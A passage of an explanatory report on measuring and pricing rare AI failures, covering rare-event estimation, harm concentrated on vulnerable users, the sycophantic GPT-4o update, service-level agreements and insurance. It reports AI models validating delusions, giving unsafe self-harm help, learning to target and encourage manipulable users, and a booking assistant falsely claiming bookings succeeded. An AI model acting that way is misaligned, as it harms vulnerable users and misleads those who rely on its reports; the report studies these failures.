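*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also used tiny models. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, just as nine successive one-in-ten chances make one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat ARC's pairing method on two of the three model sizes and roughly tied on the third. The pairing method could do better when underestimates counted for much more, because its estimates tended to be high. The best method therefore depends on who bears the harm from an underestimate, and a developer with a low α has less reason to choose the more cautious pairing method.

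In 2026 ARC also estimated probabilities from a network's weights without running the network. In its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times too rare to measure by sampling with the same computing power. So far the method works only on simple, untrained networks with random weights.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that researchers can't yet predict from the workings of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve even simple maths problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To learn about one-in-ten-million failures in today's large models, developers will have to take very large samples or extrapolate from smaller ones.

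### What outsiders can see

Buyers and independent researchers have no private logs to replay. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Even though the replayed conversations were two or three years old, the estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

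It doesn't help much with rare failures, though. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a failure must occur in about 1 in 33,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing even once in 100,000. At that rate, a billion messages a day would produce about 30,000 failures, six times OpenAI's floor. In a test of 100,000 conversations, Model B from the earlier example, which fails once in 100,000 uses, would produce one failure on average. Model A, which is ten times safer, would probably produce none, so a buyer could not confidently tell the two apart.

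WildChat is also a poor basis for estimating how agents behave. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents' work, such as lying about tools, estimation errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made the estimates only slightly worse on average but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

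The researchers could measure WildChat's error only because they had OpenAI's private logs to compare it with. An outsider running the same test on another company's model would not know whether the answer was off by a factor of two or twenty. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others.

Buyers therefore depend on what developers choose to disclose. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on traffic similar to real use. But some figures in these reports are not estimates of p. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI notes that error rates on its deliberately difficult conversations do not represent average traffic.

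OpenAI's researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. Doing so makes it harder for a developer to change its predictions after seeing the results. But OpenAI still chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions and counted the failures in logs that outsiders can't inspect. A careless developer could use more lenient graders and publish a better-looking record.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public sets of volunteered conversations against their private logs, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public sets. This would protect users' privacy, but buyers would have to trust the developer's report of the comparison. An independent auditor with access to several developers' logs could grade them all by the same rules.

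## Whether failures fall mainly on vulnerable and unusual users

A developer that knows how often its model fails may still not know which users are affected. In most of the running example, each of 100 million users faces the same small risk. If the failures are concentrated in a small group, the average failure rate is a poor guide to almost any user's own risk, and most buyers have less reason to care about the failures.

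### One average, very different risks

Suppose one user in 1,000 is vulnerable in some way, and the model fails only with these 100,000 people, once in every 1,000 of their uses. The group accounts for a thousandth of all uses, so the average failure rate is still one in a million, and there are still 365,000 failures a year. The next table shows what happens with smaller and larger groups if everybody uses the model 10 times a day.

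| Share of users at risk | Failure rate for those users | Failures per year for each of them | People with at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in a million | 0.004 | 364,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 306,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 97,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 37 | 10,000 |

If one user in 1,000 is at risk and each failure does $10,000 of harm, each at-risk user suffers about $36,500 of harm a year. The average over all users is still $36.50.

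A random test would be as likely as before to miss these failures, but testers who knew which people were at risk could find them with a thousandth of the testing. By the rule of three, if members of the group used the system 3,000 times without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that the group's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. A random sample would need 3 million uses to include 3,000 from the group.

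### How clustering changes the pressure from buyers

When failures cluster in a small group of users, developers usually face less market pressure to prevent them. If 99.9% of users face no risk, those users have no selfish reason to pay for a safer model, even if the developer publishes the failure rate for every group. For them the harm is much like an externality, although the victims are also customers.

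The victims also have little financial leverage over the developer. If all 100,000 left, and each brought in the $200 of yearly profit assumed earlier, the developer would lose $20 million a year. The harm they suffer each year is more than 180 times that loss. Their departure would also cut the model's average failure rate to zero, even if nobody had fixed the model.

Many of the users harmed might keep using a chatbot because they don't recognise the harm. A person whose chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on them may feel that somebody finally understands. Doctors have begun to describe cases of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots validate a patient's distorted beliefs. According to *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026), 61% of these cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Whether that share is unusually high depends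 on how common first episodes are among the centre's other patients. But someone in a first episode may have no diagnosis yet, so neither they nor the developer would know in advance that they were at risk.

When failures repeatedly harm the same identifiable people, the pressure on developers to prevent them can be stronger. Someone who has had four failures in a year can notice a problem without statistics. If the victims share a school or a patients' charity, they can compare experiences, and an organisation can test the product for them.

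Teenagers have outside groups that test chatbots for them and parents who can act on the findings, even if those parents have never seen a bad reply. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Chakarian (2026) also reported, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, that safeguards meant to warn parents about suicide risk had failed to do so. There is no obvious equivalent of this help for adults who are slowly losing touch with reality.

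### Distress among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, the first two percentages come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

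These figures measure distress among users, not failures by the model. ChatGPT may have answered many of these people well, and the figures don't show that it caused their distress. They are rough estimates of the size of the groups that a bad reply could harm most.

Even that size is uncertain, because when real cases are so rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. OpenAI compares detecting these cases to screening for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

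A low average failure rate could hide a much higher rate among vulnerable users, as a rough calculation shows. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The later Deployment Simulation study flagged unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. If all those replies were to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, about 1 in 14 of those messages would have received unsafe help. The true share could be very different, because the two figures concern different models and graders, and some people ask about self-harm for reasons other than suicidal thoughts.

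Tests that simulate users in crisis also find high failure rates. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted a conversation as seriously harmful if it contained at least five warning signs. When the simulated user was having suicidal thoughts, 30% to 100% of conversations on the companion apps Character.AI and Replika met that standard, depending on the user and the type of character. When the user was planning suicide, 70% to 100% did. Among general-purpose chatbots, Grok's rate was 100% for every simulated user who was planning suicide, while Gemini, GPT and Claude did better. Each percentage comes from only ten conversations, so even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 75%, but these rates are still far higher than one in a million.

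The signs of a crisis can also be subtle. The company Mpathic tested six major models in 300 suicide-related role plays designed by 50 clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) adds that harm can build up over a conversation without any single reply looking catastrophic, so filters that check one reply at a time largely miss it. A developer that counts bad replies could therefore underestimate the number of harmful conversations.

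OpenAI acted on what it found by changing ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It estimates that, compared with the version it had released in August, replies falling short of its standards became 65% less common for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. This is good evidence that a developer can use aggregate data to reduce failures that no individual buyer could have measured.

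However, OpenAI published the percentage reductions without the starting rates, so nobody outside the company can work out how many bad replies remained. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found smaller reductions, of 39% to 52%, and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

It is also unclear what made OpenAI look for signs of psychological distress. It announced the improvements two months after Adam Raine's parents sued. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that earlier that year OpenAI's investigators had searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for distress. So OpenAI had the conversations in its records before anyone searched them for this problem.

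OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop and that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. But help may still come too late after a conversation is found. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

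### When users approve of the failure

The strongest evidence on how users react comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify Anthropic's records of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, or to judge or act against their own values.

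About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by Claude confirming a delusion about a government plot. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because they were in an acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distortion and about 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

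The risk varied widely by topic and rose with the user's vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. A company that uses Claude only to write code would, like the bank, learn almost nothing about this risk from its own records.

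Potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm, since a user can read a flattering reply and ignore it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that somebody had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that somebody had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These signs, such as an expression of regret, had to appear in the same conversation, so the researchers think the true rates are probably higher. However, classifier errors could have inflated the measured rates. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

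The researchers also checked how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or made value judgments against their own values.

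People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But the result still counts against the expectation that customers will punish this kind of failure. In the earlier calculations, α was never below zero, but it can be negative if customers reward a failure. Suppose a reply does $10,000 of harm and the developer bears 1% of it, or $100. If the same reply persuades the user to keep subscribing for another year, at $200 of profit, the developer is $100 better off and α is −0.01.

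Developers may correct for the problems with such ratings when they train models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use in training, which scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts designed to draw out distorting replies, the share of such replies changed little when the researchers chose the replies the model scored highest. Using the scoring model therefore avoided the worst effect of users' ratings without solving the problem.

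### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released a model that users rated too highly. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The training for this update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. Engineers made many candidate versions and gave a few of the best to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back each day.

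The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that expert testers felt something was slightly wrong but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers chose to rely on good numbers from users despite their own experts' doubts.

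OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

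This episode supports the case for trusting the market. Complaints and embarrassment achieved in a weekend what the experts' warnings had not, without action by a court or regulator. The flattery was easy to notice, though, because anyone could find it by asking about a silly business idea. The episode therefore shows that users can punish bad average-case behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about harm that only a few people suffer.

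GG, the version that OpenAI restored, is more informative about those people. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The company went back to GG anyway because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Those cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was responsible, but they are a reason not to treat the end of public complaints about HH as proof that vulnerable users were safe.

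The user tests could easily have missed such people. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version, and 1,000 of them start using the chatbot daily, while 70 existing daily users suffer so badly that they never come back. The company still gains 930 daily users. If the 70 become dependent on the chatbot instead, they return more often and the test result looks even better.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These messages are unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure against a safety improvement. Yet OpenAI announced its large cuts in undesired replies that same month, so the pressure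 didn't stop all safety work.

### Models that learn whom to flatter

Training on users' ratings could, in principle, produce a model that behaves badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave them for encouragement to go ahead.

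Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Because it could tell the two groups apart, it could gain approval from the 2% without losing any from the rest.

Standard tests didn't reveal the change. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better, but it sometimes produced strange new behavior. In a separate task, a booking assistant had learned to hide technical errors by claiming that bookings had succeeded. After filtering, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk customers out of booking.

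The experiment used no real people, and the researchers wrote the rule that made vulnerable users reward bad advice. Its main model, Llama-3-8B, was small even in 2024, though the researchers saw similar behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters. The study therefore shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how often it does. A group of 2% is nearly 30 times as large as the 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the effect showed little sign of fading as groups got smaller.

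### Disability and language

Failures can also cluster because a user's speech or writing is unlike most of what the developer tested. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through it in spring 2023, some from speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from speakers without it. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false medical condition. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

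The researchers suspect that pauses contribute to the failures, because the system has nothing to transcribe during silence. Speakers with aphasia were silent for 41% of their recordings on average, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

A rate of 1.7% is far too high to count as rare, and the gap between the groups is modest. A small group can also have a higher failure rate without suffering most of the failures. Only about 0.06% of people have aphasia. If they used Whisper as much as everyone else, they would account for less than 0.1% of the cases where it invents text.

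A later audit, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests a wider gap. It confirmed 56 cases of Whisper inventing text in transcripts from October 2023, and 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia. Those people supplied about 70% of the recordings, so an even spread would have given them about 39 cases. All six services in the audit also made ordinary mistakes more often with speakers who had aphasia. Whisper was the third most accurate for people with mild aphasia and the least accurate for those with the most severe aphasia. A clinic that chose a service by its average score could therefore pick the worst one for some of its patients, who would have no say in the choice.

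This problem was probably easier to fix because the affected group was identifiable and a set of recordings was public. By December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 recordings on which it had done so that spring. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) tested its own system on the same recordings and found no harmful inventions, though the system repeated itself on ten of them. Whisper's underlying weakness remained, however. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

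People who write in a second language are a much larger group, but they may find it harder to notice a problem. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested three leading models of the time and found that inaccurate answers and refusals were more common for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The least fluent requests received substantially worse replies than the most fluent. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they imitated weaknesses in vocabulary and style.

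Both studies mainly concern average quality, so they don't show that rare, serious failures follow the same pattern. Second-language speakers are also numerous enough for developers to want them as customers. But someone who always writes in halting English can't compare the replies they get with those a fluent writer would get in the same conversation.

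## What AI contracts and insurance policies pay for

Business customers' contracts do include numerical targets with penalties for missing them, but nearly all of these targets concern whether the service is running and how fast it responds. If buyers wanted protection from rare failures and could bargain for it, their contracts would show its price. For example, a developer might promise that fewer than one answer in a million will do serious harm, and pay its customers whenever it broke that promise.

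### How a service-level agreement works

In a service-level agreement, a seller promises to meet a threshold on some measure and to give the customer a credit if it misses. The usual measure is uptime, the share of time the service is working. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month.

In its *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services*, Microsoft (2025) promises 99.9% uptime for AI models that businesses use through its Azure cloud. Customers can claim back 10% of the month's fee if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% if it falls below 99%.

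Suppose an online shop pays Microsoft $1,000 a month for a model that it uses around the clock, and every request fails for eight hours. Uptime for the month is about 98.9%, so the shop can claim a $250 credit. If the outage cost it $20,000 in sales, it bears the other $19,750. Microsoft does not compensate for lost revenue. The credit never exceeds the month's fee and is the only remedy Microsoft allows for poor performance. Microsoft still has a good reason to avoid outages, because an outage can hit many customers at once and all of them will notice.

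Wrong answers don't affect uptime. Microsoft counts a request as failed only if it returns an error code. A reply that tells a parent to give a dangerous dose of medicine returns a success code, so it counts as successful. Providers also count ordinary faults differently. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* defines downtime as more than 5% of requests failing. If 4% of requests failed all month, Microsoft would owe a 25% credit, while Google would record no downtime.

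A promise of 99.9% would be far too loose for rare failures anyway. A company that calls a model 100 million times a year would have to receive more than 100,000 seriously harmful answers before it was owed anything. Even Model B from the earlier example would give it only about 1,000 such answers.

### Paying extra for reliability

Some customers pay more for a stronger promise. With OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, a business buys capacity in advance for at least 30 days. For GPT-5.5, a unit of 50,000 tokens a minute costs $750 a day, so the smallest purchase is $22,500. In return, OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime and a speed above 50 tokens per second 99% of the time. It measures speed on the median request in each five-minute period, so the promise covers typical speed, and almost half the requests could be much slower without breaking it.

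OpenAI also sells faster processing without an advance purchase, under the name Fast mode (Priority processing until July 2026). According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, there is no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra, though some large customers may get credits when older models miss their targets. Google Cloud and Microsoft promise to meet speed targets 99% of the time for customers who reserve capacity. Customers cannot pay more for fewer harmful answers in any of these tiers.

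### What developers promise about answers

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's standard business agreement, both companies supply their services "as is" and decline to promise accurate output. They also limit what they owe a business customer to roughly what it paid them in the previous 12 months. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, shows that OpenAI's cap was still in place in its 2026 terms. ConductAtlas also quotes a similar cap in Google's terms for the Gemini API. For individual subscribers, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) sets the cap at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

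| Provider and customer | Uptime | Speed | Accurate or harmless answers | Most the provider owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses | 99.9% in Scale Tier | Target met 99% of the time in Scale Tier | No promise | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, individuals | No promise | No promise | No promise | 12 months' payments or $100 |
| Anthropic, businesses | No promise in general terms | No promise in general terms | No promise | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
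| Google, Gemini | Credit for missed target | Target met 99% of the time with reserved capacity | No credit | 12 months' payments for the Gemini API |
| Microsoft, Azure models | 99.9% | Target met 99% of the time with reserved capacity | No credit | One month's fee in service credits |

Customers also take on duties. Anthropic requires business customers to warn their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make people who use its agents responsible for whatever the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Some deployers pass the risk on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat Anthropic's warning and bind the software company's customers to Anthropic's terms.

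The caps are low compared with the harm in the running example. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT could recover at most $240 for a failure that did $10,000 of damage, or 2.4% of the loss. A free user could recover at most $100, or 1%. Either user would first have to show that OpenAI owed them something, which is difficult when it never promised an accurate answer. Users also give up the right to join a class action, which is how many people with small losses usually share the cost of a lawsuit. They can still go to a small-claims court alone.

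These clauses have limits. They apply only as far as the law allows, and British law, for example, does not let a business limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Nor can a contract take away the rights of somebody who never agreed to it, such as the patient whose scan the clinic's agent cancelled. So contracts do most to lower α where the victim is a customer and the loss is purely financial. (Such losses also fall outside the new European product liability rules.)

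### Exceptions

Anthropic and OpenAI do accept liability for one kind of harmful output. If someone sues a business customer claiming that a model's output infringed copyright or other intellectual property, the developer will defend the customer and pay any resulting settlement or damages. Neither company caps this promise, which is called an indemnity. Any one answer presumably has a tiny chance of leading to such a payment, so developers can evidently take on a rare and expensive risk when they want to.

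Copyright infringement is easier to indemnify than bad advice, because a court decides whether infringement happened and the developer chose the training data that made copying possible. The indemnities also exclude claims that the customer helped cause. Anthropic does not pay for claims that arise because the customer modified the output, and OpenAI does not pay if the customer switched off relevant safety features. A developer could write similar exclusions into a warranty against dangerous medical advice.

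Microsoft's terms for an email filter come closest to putting a price on rare mistakes. The customer can claim a 25% credit if the filter wrongly treats legitimate business email as spam more than once in 250,000 messages, or four times in a million. The credit rises to 50% above one in 10,000 and to 100% above one in 100. These are errors of judgment by a working system, so sellers can write contracts that cover such errors even when they are very rare.

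However, the promise excludes messages that the filter puts in the junk folder, personal email, and messages mainly in languages other than English. The customer must send in the complete original messages and accept that judging them is subjective and that Microsoft will estimate the error rate in good faith. If the rate covers only the customer's own mail, a company that processes a million messages a month would have to find five wrongly blocked ones to get any credit. These errors are still easier to recognise than a wrong dose, because anybody who reads a blocked email can usually tell whether it was spam.

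Other sellers charge only when the AI does its job. In 2023 Intercom, a maker of customer service software, began charging 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent resolved. This gives the seller a direct reason to improve average-case reliability, but only a weak reason to prevent rare failures. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, so it could earn 99 cents for a confident wrong answer. Even a seller that recognised every failure and waived the fee would lose only 99 cents each time. For a failure that did $10,000 of harm, that is an α of about 0.0001.

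Catalini and colleagues expect sellers to go further and compete on how well they insure and guarantee what agents do, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Sellers with high failure rates would then have to charge more, which would put the missing price on failures. This is a prediction from their theory, and current standard terms are evidence against it. They also observe that the first popular AI products produced output that people could check in seconds. Guarantees will probably also appear first for work that is easy to check, where buyers need them least.

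### Why correctness is hard to promise

A monitoring program can detect an error code, but somebody has to judge whether an answer was wrong. Experts often disagree about that, as clinicians did when rating ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. A buyer and a seller with money at stake would probably disagree even more often.

Luck is also a problem when failure rates are very low. Suppose a developer promises no more than one failure per million uses. A company with 100 million calls a year makes about 8.3 million a month, so it should expect about eight failures a month from Model A, which just meets the promise. If the contract paid out at 16 failures, Model A's developer would pay wrongly in only about 1% of months. Model B would produce about 83 failures a month and breach the promise practically every month. A customer this large could therefore enforce the contract, provided it could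 recognise failures. A company with a million calls a year could not, because it should expect only one failure a year from Model A, and that failure would push the rate for that month far above the promised one.

The deployer can also contribute to a failure. A bank that builds a chatbot writes the model's standing instructions, chooses the documents it can read and decides whether employees check its answers. After a failure, the bank and the developer can dispute whether the model or the instructions caused it. If the developer paid for every failure, the bank would have less reason to check the chatbot's answers. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

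The same mistake can also cost almost nothing in a game and a great deal in a hospital. A developer that charged both customers the same price per token, and covered both for their losses, would have to charge the game company for the hospital's risk. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the risk with deployers, who know how they use the answers. The argument is weaker where the cheapest remedy is more safety training, because deployers can't retrain the model.

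### What a large customer negotiated

Published terms may make developers look less accountable than they are, because large customers negotiate their own contracts and usually keep them private. One exception is the agreement OpenAI signed with California State University in January 2025.

The university won several concessions. Its contract exempts breaches of confidentiality from the liability cap, which OpenAI's standard terms do not. The university can take disputes to court, while ordinary business customers must go to arbitration. If an update makes the service materially worse, the university can leave and get a partial refund. It can demand OpenAI's latest security assessments, and serious shortfalls count as a breach of contract. OpenAI also had to carry at least $10 million of insurance against data breaches if it handled protected data, and $5 million of professional liability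 insurance if the work involved professional services.

The terms on wrong answers hardly changed. OpenAI still did not guarantee that the output would be accurate, the university remained solely responsible for evaluating it, and the 12-month cap still applied to most claims. A separate agreement that OpenAI offers through a US government supplier has a similar emphasis and adds a refund for services that OpenAI discontinues.

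The university's lawyers rewrote much of the contract and got their changes mainly on data, security and refunds, for which lawyers have standard wording and auditors have established tests. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the university asked for a promise of accuracy, and a bank or hospital group may have obtained more since then.

### How an insurer would price rare failures

A deployer that can't pass the risk back to the developer can try to insure it. To set the premium, an insurer multiplies the expected number of claims by the average cost of a claim, then adds amounts for its expenses, the cost of holding capital against bad years, and profit.

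If one failure in ten leads to a $10,000 claim, the company with 100 million calls a year should expect 100 failures and 10 claims with Model A, which would cost $100,000. If the insurer needs 35% of each premium for expenses, capital and profit, it would charge $100,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $154,000 a year. With Model B, the premium would be $1.54 million. If the insurer could tell the models apart, the company would therefore save almost $1.4 million a year by choosing A, even if nobody there had ever noticed a failure.

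Insurers are well placed to learn the difference because they collect claims from many deployers. But developers replace their models often, so past claims may involve a model that nobody uses any more. Insurers can also charge today for the expected cost of future lawsuits, but they have no reason to charge for harm that nobody will claim for. In this example, nine failures in ten never lead to a claim, so the premium covers only a tenth of the harm.

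### When one flaw hits everyone

Insurance works by pooling risks. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, an insurer that covers them all should expect to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be within about $20 million of that, so the insurer can safely promise to pay.

Companies that use the same model may have losses that are not independent. Let n be the number of policyholders, p the chance that each has a loss, L the size of the loss, and ρ the correlation between any two policyholders' losses. A correlation of 0 means that the losses are unrelated, and 1 means that they always happen together. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

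L√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

The expected total is $100 million in every row of this table:

| Correlation, ρ | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $315 million |
| 1 | $995 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the total payout ten times as variable as it would be with no correlation. If the correlation is 1, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Adding policyholders who use the same model doesn't help, because the payout in the worst year grows as fast as the premiums.

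The failures in the running example are easier to insure as long as they stay scattered, because a thousand unrelated failures a day would produce a steady, predictable flow of claims. The danger for insurers is a change that raises every customer's failure rate at once. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached ChatGPT's users within days. An update that spread as quickly and made serious failures ten times as common could raise claims on every policy in the same month.

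In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. A deployer whose policy has such an exclusion must bear any excluded loss itself or buy separate cover.

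The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This kind of trigger depends on average reliability, which would barely change if one-in-a-million failures became ten times as common.

### When insurers make their customers safer

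Insurance can also make failures more common, because an insured company has less to lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, but gives plenty of evidence on both sides.

Insurers can make customers pay the first part of each loss, inspect them, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. Some also pay for research. For example, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Millions of separate drivers could hardly have organised this. But insurers have also underpriced policies to win customers, and have encouraged companies to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid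 liability.

Trout argues that insurers can improve on existing incentives only where something has already distorted them. One distortion is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Compulsory insurance helps by making the company pay premiums in advance for a disaster it could never afford. Trout cites evidence from environmental liability that requiring insurance can improve outcomes.

By this reasoning, insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm people who are not customers. They can help least with small accidents that harm customers, because market pressure already supplements the law there. Trout's example of a small accident is a consumer who follows an AI model's faulty advice, and many of the failures in the running example are of this kind. But the argument depends on customers responding to danger. Trout accepts that sellers take less care when buyers find a product's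 safety harder to judge, and buyers can learn very little about a one-in-a-million failure. Insurers may therefore be able to help more with small accidents than the general rule implies, at least for failures that lead to claims.

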